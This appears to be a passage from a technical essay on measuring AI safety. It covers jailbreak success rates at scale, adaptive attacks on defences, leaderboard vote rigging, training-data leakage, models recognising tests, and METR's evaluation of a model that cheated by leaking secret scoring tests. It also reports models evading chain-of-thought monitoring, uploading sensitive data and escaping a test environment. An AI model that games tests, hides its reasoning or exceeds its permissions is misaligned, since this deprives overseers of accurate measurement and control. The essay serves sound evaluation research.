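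When the attacker chooses the inputs, the evaluator in principle needs to estimate the highest success rate that any attack within the rules could reach. Nobody can try every attack, so evaluators usually estimate the success rate of a particular attack at a stated budget, such as 100 attempts per request.

### Success within k attempts

Let p_i be the chance that a single attempt on request i succeeds. If attempts are independent and there are m requests, the share of requests on which at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

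ASR@k = (1/m) Σ_i [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

The table shows three attacks with the same one-shot ASR of 1%. In the middle column, p follows a Beta distribution with α = 0.1 and β = 9.9. About two-thirds of requests have a p below 1 in 1,000, and a few have a much higher p.

| Attempts per request | Every request has p = 1% | p varies between requests | 1% of requests always succeed, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
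| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% | 1% |

For a given one-shot rate, ASR@k is highest when all requests are equally difficult, because repeated attempts add little on requests where the attack almost always succeeds or almost always fails. A one-shot rate of 1% is therefore compatible with any ASR@100 between 1% and 63%.

Which of two attacks is stronger can also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets, so a claim that one is stronger needs to state that number. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared a trained attack model with random changes to a request's letters, both against GPT-4.1-mini. Their fitted distributions imply single-attempt success rates of about 27% for the trained model and 15% for the random changes. By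 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and at 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model.

### Forecasting a large budget from a small one

Making 1,000 attempts on every request is expensive, so Feng and colleagues forecast the result from a smaller test. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution across requests, whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The number of successes on each request then follows a Beta-Binomial distribution. The forecast takes three steps:

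1. Make n attempts on each request and count the successes.
2. Find the α and β that make these counts most probable.
3. Calculate the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts as (share unbroken after n attempts) × (n/N)^α.

The last step works because the average of (1 − p)^N over a Beta distribution shrinks in proportion to N^−α when N is large. After many attempts, nearly all the unbroken requests have a p close to zero, and α determines how common such requests are. Making ten times as many attempts cuts the unbroken share to 10% of its previous value if α = 1, but only to 69% if α = 0.16.

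For example, the trained attack model broke about 63.4% of requests within 100 attempts, leaving 36.6% unbroken. With α = 0.16, the unbroken share after 1,000 attempts should be 36.6% × 0.1^0.16, or about 25%, so the forecast success rate is about 75%. The paper's own forecast, averaged over five runs, was 74.3%, and the actual rate was 75.2%.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests, with three attacks, two target models and two judges. For each of the 12 combinations they made 10,000 attempts per request, drew 100 of these at random and forecast ASR@1000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but its detailed results agree with 1.66.)

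The baseline is easy to beat because it uses the observed success rate on each request as the true p. It therefore predicts that attacks on a request with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed, and that attacks on a request with one success will almost certainly succeed within 1,000. Its forecast for ASR@1000 is practically the same as ASR@100. The method's small absolute error is better evidence for it than the size of its improvement over the baseline.

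Another common approach is to plot the success rate against the number of attempts on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line through the points. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* why this often gives poor predictions. The points all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are much more precise than others. The slope at small budgets may also differ from the slope at large ones. In their tests on two sets of maths and coding problems and one set of harmful requests, the line sometimes predicted success rates above 100%, and a Beta-Binomial fit came closer to the true rates.

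Kazdan and colleagues also propose spending more attempts on the hardest requests. For a simple estimator of ASR@k, they derive that the most attempts should go to requests with a p of about 1/(2k). To forecast ASR@1000, the most informative requests are those where about one in 2,000 attempts succeeds. A request where half the attempts succeed adds almost no information, since at least one success in 1,000 attempts is almost certain. This allocation had a clear advantage on some artificial data, but they found the advantage hard to isolate on real data.

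Spreading a fixed number of attempts over many requests may help more than repeating attempts on a few. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues with 10,000 attempts, the estimate of α was most precise with about 1,000 requests and ten attempts on each. Few benchmarks have that many harmful requests. With roughly 8,000 real attempts, the average forecast error was 2.2 or 2.3 points whether those attempts covered 40, 80 or 159 requests.

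### What breaks the forecast

The Beta distribution failed the paper's goodness-of-fit test at the 5% level for three of the 12 combinations. The average forecast error was about 2.9 percentage points for those three and about 1.2 for the other nine. The largest error was among the three, a forecast of 82.5% for a true rate of 88.6%. Across all 12 combinations, nine forecasts were too low and two were too high. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts tend to be too low but haven't found the cause.

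Requests that an attack can never break cause the opposite error. A Beta distribution gives every request some chance of being broken, so the forecast rises towards 100% as the budget grows. If a share π of requests is unbreakable, the true rate levels off at 1 − π. In the example above, the forecast for 100,000 attempts is 88%, but if a fifth of the requests were unbreakable, the true rate couldn't exceed 80%. Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula that includes π, but a small test provides little information about its value. If an attack breaks a request once in 10,000 attempts on average, 100 attempts will all fail 99% of the time, so the test usually can't distinguish that request from an unbreakable one.

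Small errors in α greatly change the estimated number of attempts needed to reach a high success rate. For the trained attack model to break 95% of requests, the formula gives about 25 million attempts with α = 0.16 and 2 million with α = 0.20. Feng and colleagues report three such forecasts that were off by between 4% and 19%, but they used 200 attempts to forecast budgets that were actually only 223 to 484 attempts.

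The main forecasts all extrapolate to ten times the budget and use one benchmark. The fitted α and β describe one set of requests under one attack, model and judge, so changing any of these requires a new fit. The "true" rates are also based on the judge's verdicts, so they include its false positives.

The most serious limitation is the assumption that p stays fixed from one attempt to the next. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that learn from earlier attempts, including jailbreaks that revise the prompt after each refusal. If an attacker learns, p rises during the attack, and a curve fitted to independent attempts will probably underestimate the success rate. A provider that suspends accounts after repeated suspicious requests would lower the true rate.

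### Variation over attack settings

Most attacks have settings, such as the instructions for the model that rewrites the request or the number of rounds of rewriting. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that papers should report results for all the settings they tested, and propose two measures:

Variant Sensitivity Measure = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

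Union Coverage = share of requests that at least one setting breaks

The first measure is 0 if all settings work equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. The researchers applied both measures to nine settings of PAIR and 36 settings of an attack that teaches the model a letter code. They tried each setting once on each of the same 100 HarmBench requests.

| Attack and target model | Best ASR | Mean ASR | Variant Sensitivity Measure | Union Coverage |
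|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Letter code, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Letter code, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Letter code, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

A reader who saw only the 81% for Mistral-7B would not know that the average setting succeeds a fifth as often. The full results also show that the best setting left all 26 letters unchanged, so the 81% is poor evidence that the code itself is an effective attack.

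Both measures depend heavily on which settings the researchers include. Twenty of the 36 settings on Mistral-7B had an ASR of 2% or less. If the grid had contained only the six settings that leave the letters unchanged, the mean ASR would have been 66%, and the Variant Sensitivity Measure would have been 0.19 instead of 0.80. Researchers can therefore raise the Variant Sensitivity Measure by adding ineffective settings. Maple and colleagues partly address this by asking researchers to list their settings and state how they weight them in the mean.

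Union Coverage mixes the effect of using different templates with the effect of making more attempts. Maple and colleagues interpret the gap between 69% and 88% as a sign that PAIR's three instruction templates succeed on different requests. But the 88% comes from trying all three templates, while the 69% comes from trying only one. With three rounds of rewriting, the templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests. If every request were equally hard, three independent attempts with those rates would succeed on 93%, so extra attempts alone could account for the whole gain. Running the best template three times would show whether using different templates adds anything.

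Choosing the best setting after seeing the results also exaggerates its success rate. If 36 settings all had a true ASR of 50% and were each tested independently on 100 requests, the highest measured ASR would average about 61%. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the setting on one set of requests and measuring its ASR on another.

### Variation between runs and verdicts

Repeating an attack with the same settings can give a different attack success rate (ASR), because the attack, the target model and the judge may all involve chance. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured this variation for four attacks, five target models and two judges. They varied the random seed, which fixes the sequence of random choices, and the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

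They counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge called it harmful in every one of k evaluations. Going from one evaluation to ten lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points in the 11 combinations they tested. PAIR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The order of the attacks stayed the same. When they set the judge's temperature to zero, so that it nearly always gave the same verdict on the same output, the ASR no longer fell as k rose. The fall therefore came from the judge's randomness. Raising the judge's temperature from zero to one lowered the ASR by 15 to 54 points. (The paper's introduction calls this an increase, but its detailed results show a decrease.)

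Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one changes what the attack success rate (ASR) measures, so it doesn't support Monteuuis and colleagues' conclusion that an ASR from a single verdict is too high. If q is the chance of a harmful verdict, one evaluation per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the average q, while the stricter rule estimates the average of q^10. A response that the judge flags 90% of the time counts as a success under the stricter rule only 35% of the time. The stricter rule is useful for finding jailbreaks that work reliably, but an attacker who needs only one success can ignore the failures.

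Changing the attack's random seed moved its success rate by up to 20 points in most combinations and by 50 in one group. The comparison used only ten requests, so one different outcome shifts the rate by ten points. If the attack had an independent 70% chance of succeeding on each request, the highest and lowest of five runs would typically differ by more than 30 points. Most of the observed differences are therefore no larger than sampling error would produce, and this part of the study is mainly evidence that ten requests are too few.

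### From the top of a ranking to the bottom

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows how much a ranking can depend on the evaluation procedure. The study ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 requests from AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. It scored the results three ways: a search for common refusal phrases, a fine-tuned classifier, and the language model Qwen3 using StrongREJECT's scoring instructions.

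One attack translates each request into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and translates the answers back. It had the highest average ASR of the eight attacks under both the phrase search (96.0%) and the classifier (62.7%). Under Qwen3 it had the lowest, at 2.7%, which is below the 8% for the same requests with no attack. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final answers only repeated the request in English, which contains no refusal phrase but gives an attacker no useful information.

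The scorer's effect on ASR also depends on the attack budget. When the researchers sent Llama 2 the original requests once each, all three scorers gave an ASR of 0%. The gap described earlier, between 100% under the phrase search and 50% under Qwen3, appeared only after 100 attempts per request.

A change in the attack procedure reversed another ranking. On the Vicuna model, an attack that rewrites requests led one that wraps them in fiction by 64% to 32%. The first could generate up to 25 answers per request and the second only one. When both could submit at most five answers, the fiction attack led by 66% to 16%. With 50 requests, each gap has a standard error of about ten points, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. But the new procedure also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of answers alone doesn't explain the reversal.

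The study shows that none of these ASRs is very informative unless the scorer and the budget are reported with it. It covers three small models, with only one run of the full experiment, and has no independent human labels to establish which scorer is right about any particular answer.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Developers often test a defence on a published collection of attack prompts. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack to get round it. If S is the set of attacks in the test and A is the set of attacks the rules allow, then:

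highest ASR among attacks in S ≤ highest ASR among attacks in A

Ignoring sampling and judge errors, a fixed test gives a lower bound on what an adaptive attacker can achieve. The bound may be very loose, and adding more prompts of the same kind won't tighten it. If a defence blocks all 3,000 prompts drawn at random from a large collection of known attacks, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate for that collection is 0.1%. The test gives no upper limit for attacks designed after the defence.

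In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how loose the bound can be by attacking 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in data an AI system reads). Most of the original papers had reported an ASR near zero. The adaptive attacks reached an ASR above 90% against most of the 12 defences, and the researchers checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks weren't exploiting the scoring.

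Even these results are only lower bounds. In a selected subset of cases, one of the automated attacks succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a public competition collectively succeeded every time. The competition had over 500 participants, so part of that difference may reflect a larger budget rather than greater skill. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust. A high ASR from an adaptive attack is strong evidence against a defence, but the strength of the evidence from a low ASR depends on the effort put into the attack, so the report should describe that effort in detail.

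### Comparing two defences

Nasr and colleagues tested each of the 12 defences on the benchmark from its original paper, using the attack they expected to work best against it. They warn that the results aren't necessarily comparable, so the figures can't be read as a ranking. A defence that lets through 70% of attacks on one benchmark may be weaker than one that lets through 95% on another.

Chouldechova and colleagues say that ASRs can be compared only if their estimands are comparable and each ASR is a valid measurement of its estimand. They recommend writing down what counts as success, which requests the claim covers and what the attacker can do. For two defences, this means holding the following equal.

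| Hold equal | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Requests and definition of success | The two ASRs estimate different quantities |
| Protected model and its output settings | A safer model makes its defence look better |
| Attempts per request and stopping rule | One defence faces 100 attempts and the other faces one |
| Attacker's access and knowledge | A defence looks strong only because the attacker didn't know how it worked |
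| Effort spent adapting the attack | The defence that received less attention looks stronger |
| Judge's error rates on each system's outputs | A difference in scoring looks like a difference in safety |

Researchers comparing defences should adapt the attack to each one separately, with the same limits on time, compute and number of attempts. If they tune prompts against one defence and reuse them on another, the second has an unfair advantage. They should also report how many harmless requests each defence blocks, since a filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero.

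Comparisons between attacks also need a baseline with the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues took the unmodified requests from a published comparison of 17 jailbreaks and sampled 50 answers to each from Llama 2 at a high temperature. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of requests. The best jailbreak in that comparison had reached 88% with about the same number of attempts, and many others were below 60%. The published baseline for unmodified requests was 31%, but it allowed only one answer per request. The judges weren't identical, so the five-point gap is uncertain. Even so, much of the apparent advantage of sophisticated jailbreaks on this model could come from repeated attempts.

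### Average and worst cases

The argument for worst-case reporting is that attackers choose their prompts and settings. Once they find ones that work better than average, they can keep using them and share them with others. If a single success can cause severe harm, such as by providing working instructions for a weapon, a low average success rate doesn't show that the system is safe. Nasr and colleagues follow the practice of computer security, which judges a system by the strongest attacker it might face.

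Worst-case success rates often approach 100% when the attacker has a large budget, and then they no longer distinguish better defences from worse ones. Suppose a defence cuts the chance of success per attempt from 10% to 1% on every request. After 1,000 attempts per request, the attack success rate is above 99.9% with or without the defence. But with the defence, the attacker needs 100 attempts on average instead of ten, which costs more and gives the provider ten times as many chances to notice. The average success rate per attempt reflects this improvement.

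Averages also indicate how well the many attackers who aren't experts would do. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters which fail against adaptive attacks can still usefully block unsophisticated ones. If an attacker picks a setting without knowing which works best, Maple and colleagues' mean is closer to the likely success rate than their maximum. An average over a published list of attacks is also easier to reproduce than a maximum, which depends on who searched for it.

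Evaluators can serve both purposes by publishing success rates for several numbers of attempts, from one to the most they can run, for both a typical attack setting and the strongest adaptive attack they found. If they keep the outcome of every attempt, others can calculate the success rate for any smaller number of attempts. Evaluators still need to state which population of attacks the average represents. A mean over 36 settings that the researchers happened to try isn't the success rate of real attackers, unless real attackers choose each of those settings equally often.

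## When a contributor or the tested model shapes the data

An attacker who picks the prompts changes what a failure rate measures, but the recorded outcomes are still real. People who contribute data, and sometimes the tested model, can influence the recorded outcomes themselves. For example, a company's staff can vote for their own model on a public leaderboard, and a model can pass a coding test by finding the hidden answers.

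Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the same kind would determine its value. When someone with a motive influences the records, the true failure rate is usually no longer identified. The evaluator can then give only a range, and beyond a certain point more data won't narrow it.

### Bounds when a contributor controls some records

Suppose a share ε of the records comes from a contributor who wants to influence the result, and the rest are a fair sample with a true failure rate of θ. If a share h of the contributor's records are failures, then:

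observed rate = (1 − ε)θ + εh

The contributor can choose any h from 0 to 1. Solving for θ at these two extremes gives the bounds on the clean rate:

(observed rate − ε) / (1 − ε) ≤ θ ≤ observed rate / (1 − ε)

With an observed rate of 20% and ε = 2%, the clean rate lies between 18.4% and 20.4%. Sampling error widens this range. With 1,000 records, the 95% Wilson interval for the observed rate runs from 17.6% to 22.6%, and applying the bounds to its endpoints gives 16.0% to 23.1%. With a million records, the range is 18.3% to 20.5%, and more records cannot narrow it below about two percentage points.

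These bounds assume that the contributor can't react to the other records. Someone who sees all the results first can do more damage by choosing which ones to change. Suppose a test of 1,000 outputs finds 20 failures. An insider who can change 2% of the results can turn all 20 failures into passes, which lowers the reported failure rate to zero. The table compares three kinds of corruption, ignoring sampling error.

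| What happens to 2% of the records | True rate if the observed rate is 20% | True rate if the observed rate is 0% |
|---|---|---|
| A fault replaces the outcomes with coin flips | 19.4% | Not possible, because the fault alone produces about 1% failures |
| A contributor supplies the records without seeing the rest | 18.4% to 20.4% | 0% |
| An insider sees every result and then changes some | 18% to 22% | 0% to 2% |

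Random faults cause the least trouble because an evaluator who knows how the fault behaves can correct for it. A contributor who only adds records can't hide failures that other people found, but an insider can. A report of zero failures is therefore much more convincing if nobody could edit or delete results after seeing them.

The same reasoning applies to comparing two models. If a contributor supplies a share ε of each model's records, the models' order is certain only if their observed rates differ by more than ε. If an insider can change a share ε of each model's results, the difference must exceed 2ε.

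The evaluator can't determine ε from the records and has to set an upper limit on it from other information, such as the share of prompts from one contractor or the share of votes from new accounts. If that limit is 5%, an observed failure rate of 5% or less is compatible with a true rate of zero.

### Rigged votes on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models by visitors' votes, hides the models' names until a visitor has voted. For *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers sent the same prompts to 22 models and trained simple classifiers on the words in the replies. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers were right more than 95% of the time about whether a reply came from a particular model. An attacker could therefore recognize a target model despite the hidden name and vote for it whenever it appears.

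The researchers used an offline copy of the leaderboard to estimate how many votes this attack would need. Moving a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro from second place to first took 696 votes, and moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first took 3,127. The attacker would have to submit far more prompts, about 45,000 and 206,000 respectively, because the target model is absent from most comparisons.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs fewer votes. The Bradley-Terry model estimates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can affect the target's rank. The attacker identifies both models in every comparison and picks the vote that most improves the target's score relative to the model one place above it. In simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes, hundreds of new votes, less than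 0.1% of the total, were enough to improve a model's rank. In one demonstration, a small Microsoft model rose 15 places with this method, compared with one place after about 27,000 ordinary votes.

This attack is strongest when the contributor can use the full voting history to choose each vote, and weaker when they can use only the published scores. Both versions can only add votes. Someone who could delete votes would need far fewer, since removing two well-chosen votes changed the top-ranked model in the analysis described earlier.

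Both studies simulated their attacks, and the researchers warned the site's operators in 2024. In a note published with the first study, the operators said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. They already had bot protection, vote limits and a system for detecting malicious users, and they were adding logins and CAPTCHA tests. These measures make an attack that needs 45,000 prompts much harder, but one that needs only a few hundred votes is harder to stop. The operators could easily miss it because the votes may look like those of visitors with consistent tastes.

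### Testing many versions and publishing one

A company can also improve its leaderboard position without false votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited data on 243 models and about two million comparisons from Chatbot Arena. They found that companies could test several private versions of a model and publish a score only for the one they released. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions before its Llama 4 release, and Google tested ten.

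Choosing the best of several measured scores favours versions that were lucky. If N versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of s, the highest score is too high by an average of:

bias = s × e_N

Here e_N is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.5 for ten versions, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models to see how large this effect could be. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% interval of about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. With that standard error, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high.

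LMArena, the company that ran the site, disputed the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the two copies' intervals overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that keeps the best of many scores is exploiting that noise.

LMArena had a stronger case on the size of the effect. In one passage of their paper, Singh and colleagues report that private testing raised the best score in their simulation by about 100 points with ten versions, but in another they report about 50 points with 20 versions. Both figures can't be right if they come from the same simulation, since testing more versions should increase the gain. LMArena objected that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and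 3,000 votes. This is plausible, because if each version has 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical versions would score about 14 points too high.

Real versions also differ in quality. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1097 and 1059, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors. LMArena argued that helping companies find their best version is a good use of the site. A company that releases the better version deserves some of the higher score. But a company with 27 attempts can fit its model to voters' tastes more closely than one with a single attempt, so the ranking partly measures the number of attempts.

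The operators' replies and policies changed over time. In a short first response, which Willison quotes on his weblog, they said they publish only the score of the model a company releases. Willison was disappointed that this answer skipped a point in the paper. If the company releases the version with the highest score, the policy still lets it publish that score.

In its longer reply, LMArena argued that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. How quickly this happens depends on whether the site keeps counting the old votes. If a version's score is 22 points too high after 1,000 votes and the site adds 2,000 fresh ones, the combined score is still about 7 points too high. Using only the fresh votes removes the bias. LMArena promised to label a score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

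Arena's policy of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, extends the preliminary label to any model that a company tested anonymously before release, until the model has "enough" fresh votes. The policy doesn't specify how many votes are enough or state that the site will discard the earlier ones. It also commits the site to a public list of retired models, which addresses another complaint by Singh and colleagues, who had counted 205 models that the site retired without an announcement. Companies may still test several private versions, and the site still shares those results only with them, although Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score.

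### Test questions in the training data

A developer can also distort a result, often unintentionally, by training a model on questions that evaluators will use to test it. Suppose 30% of the requests in a jailbreak test were in the model's training data, and the model has learned to refuse all of those. If attacks succeed on 20% of the other requests, the measured ASR will be 14%.

An evaluator can check for leakage by writing new requests of the same kind and comparing the results. With 300 old and 300 new requests, the difference between rates of 14% and 20% has a standard error of about 3 points, so it would be barely significant at the 5% level. The new requests may be easier or harder to refuse than the old ones, which would create a gap without leakage or hide one caused by leakage.

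Training on data similar to a test's can raise a model's score even if none of the test questions leak. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on a fixed amount of data and varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena. They tested the versions on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions that imitate the site's prompts, with a language model as the judge. Increasing the share from zero to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that this isn't evidence about the site itself, where people vote on new prompts. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard scores correlate strongly with the site's ranking, but a correlation across many models doesn't guarantee that training for one test improves results on the other. The experiment is good evidence that a score can rise without general improvement, but weaker evidence about how much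 any company gained on the site.

Evaluators can prevent direct leakage by keeping the questions secret. In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme, which tests models on datasets that developers can't see. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, researchers can contribute datasets and developers can submit models voluntarily. The programme has four phases and begins with a few models that process images as well as text. It initially covers quantum science, genomics and video analysis for public safety, so it doesn't yet measure jailbreaks or harmful behaviour. NIST cautions that results on so few datasets may not predict performance elsewhere.

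Even when the questions are secret, selecting the best of many submissions inflates the score. If 20 submissions each have a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are independent, the best would score about 83% on average on 500 hidden questions. The tested model must also be unable to access the questions. NIST's announcement followed reports that OpenAI models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets.

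### When a model recognises the test

Hidden questions may still look like test questions. Suppose a model recognises a test with probability d and always behaves well when it does, but otherwise fails at its normal rate, θ. The expected rate in the test is then:

observed rate = (1 − d)θ

An evaluator who knows d can recover the true rate by dividing the observed rate by 1 − d. With no failures in 300 prompts, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the observed rate is 1.0%. The table shows the resulting limit on the true rate.

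| Share of tests recognised, d | No failures in 300 prompts | No failures in 30,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 9.9% | 0.10% |
| 99% | 99% | 1.0% |
| Unknown | 100% | 100% |

A larger test helps if the evaluator can show that d, the share of tests the model recognises, is below some limit. Without that limit, the results give no useful bound on the model's failure rate, because a model that never fails and a model that recognises every test both produce no failures. The same problem occurs when there are failures. An observed rate of 2% could come from a model that fails 2% of the time and never recognises a test, or from one that fails 20% of the time but recognises 90% of tests and passes those.

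Correcting the observed failure rate requires the value of d for prompts on which the model would otherwise fail. Suppose a tenth of prompts are obviously dangerous and the model normally fails on half of those but never on the rest, so its true failure rate is 5%. If it recognises 99% of the dangerous prompts as tests and 20% of the others, its average d is about 28% and its observed failure rate is 0.05%. Correcting the observed rate with the average d would give 0.07%, about a seventieth of the true rate.

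Evaluators can learn more by varying how realistic the test is. Suppose a model fails on 1% of prompts in a standard test and 4% in a version with more realistic details. If realism affects only recognition, the model must recognise at least 75% of the standard tests, because the share it doesn't recognise, 1 − d, is four times smaller in the standard version than in the realistic one, where it can't exceed 1. The true failure rate must then be at least 4%. The comparison sets no upper limit on that rate, and it provides almost no information if neither version produces any failures.

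### Measurements of test recognition

Researchers usually measure recognition by looking for statements such as "this seems to be a test" in a model's chain of thought, the text it generates before answering. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found such statements far less often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

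This doesn't show that Sol recognised fewer tests. If w is the share of recognised tests in which the model mentions the fact, then:

share of tests with a mention = d × w

If a model mentions being tested in 5% of tests, d could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. Mentions can fall because either d or w has fallen. According to Transformer, OpenAI warns in its documentation for Sol that the model may recognise tests without revealing it. METR, which had access to Sol's chain of thought, observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the test environment.

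Even if every mention is correct, counting mentions gives only a lower limit on d, whereas a claim that a model is safe needs an upper limit. Some mentions will also be wrong, because a model may say during ordinary use that it is being tested. Evaluators would have to count mentions in real conversations too before treating mentions as evidence that a model can distinguish tests from ordinary use.

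Later models may be harder to measure in this way. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found that the newer model was better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought in some tests. thezvi concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, people should assume that future Astra models always know when they are being tested. The findings don't establish that, but they make it harder to justify any particular upper limit on d.

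A more promising approach is to measure how similar the test is to real use. If nothing distinguishes the two, a model can't behave differently in them. Williams and colleagues checked this for simulated coding sessions and found that another model could barely do better than chance at picking the real session. This evidence would be stronger if that model were at least as capable as the one being tested.

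OpenAI used the same replay approach on Sol. Transformer reports that in about one in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI staff, Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. This rate was much higher than GPT-5.5's. Test recognition probably affects this estimate less than one based on artificial prompts, because the tasks came from real work, but the staff's tasks may not resemble those of other users.

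### GPT-5.6 Sol and the three time horizons

A model can also exploit how a test is scored. METR's June 2026 evaluation of Sol defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about METR's secret scoring tests. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

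| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Assumption about those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model would have failed without cheating |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | It would have succeeded as often as in similar runs without cheating |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Exploiting the test is as good as doing the work |

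Suppose a model attempts ten 16-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly on two, fails honestly on two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those runs and 80% if cheating counts as success. Drawing a separate curve through each of these rates, with the slope from the first time-horizon example (b = 0.6), gives 50% horizons of about 3, 16 and 79 hours, respectively.

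Counting cheating as failure suits an evaluator who wants to know how often the model completes tasks within the rules. This choice understates the model's ability if it sometimes cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets past an automated check. That may interest someone who plans to rely on such checks, but it is only weak evidence of the ability to do 270 hours of work.

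Discarding the runs removes some of the most informative tasks. METR reports that discarding them left several long tasks with no data, and a strong model's 50% horizon depends heavily on such tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. With too few results from tasks this long, the curve has to extend far beyond the data, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work.

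The discarded runs probably also differ from the remaining ones, because cheating helps a model more when an honest solution is difficult. If Sol cheated mostly on tasks it would otherwise have failed, discarding those runs made its success rate on long tasks look too high.

If METR detected all the cheating, Sol's honest success rate on each task must lie between the rate that counts cheating as failure and the rate that counts it as success. But its 50% time horizon could still fall outside the range of 11.3 to 270 hours, because extra successes on short tasks can shorten it, as with Claude Opus 4.6.

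METR may also have missed some cheating. It flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the flagged runs. An unflagged successful run counts as an honest success under all three rules. METR could estimate how often it misses cheating by reviewing a random sample of these runs, as long as the reviewers can recognise the cheating.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, but it still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also places the model below the lower "High" threshold. METR relied on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is reasonable evidence for a typical new model, but the trend would be least reliable for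 a model that had improved unusually quickly, which is the kind evaluators most need to detect.

OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report and could have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential material and did not change its conclusions. METR still advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Fixing the exploited bugs and running the affected tasks again would be better than choosing between the rules, because it would provide the missing honest attempts, though a model may find new bugs. Clearer instructions may also help, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*, Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety similarly says that instructions such as "Do your own work" are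 sometimes effective.

Mazeika's organisation measures these differences with the CheatBench benchmark. IT Brew reports cheating probabilities of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek models, and 78% for Grok. The rates on METR's tasks may be very different, but a gap of this size could easily change which of two models ranks higher. If two models are equally capable, one that cheats much more looks weaker when cheating counts as failure and stronger when it counts as success.

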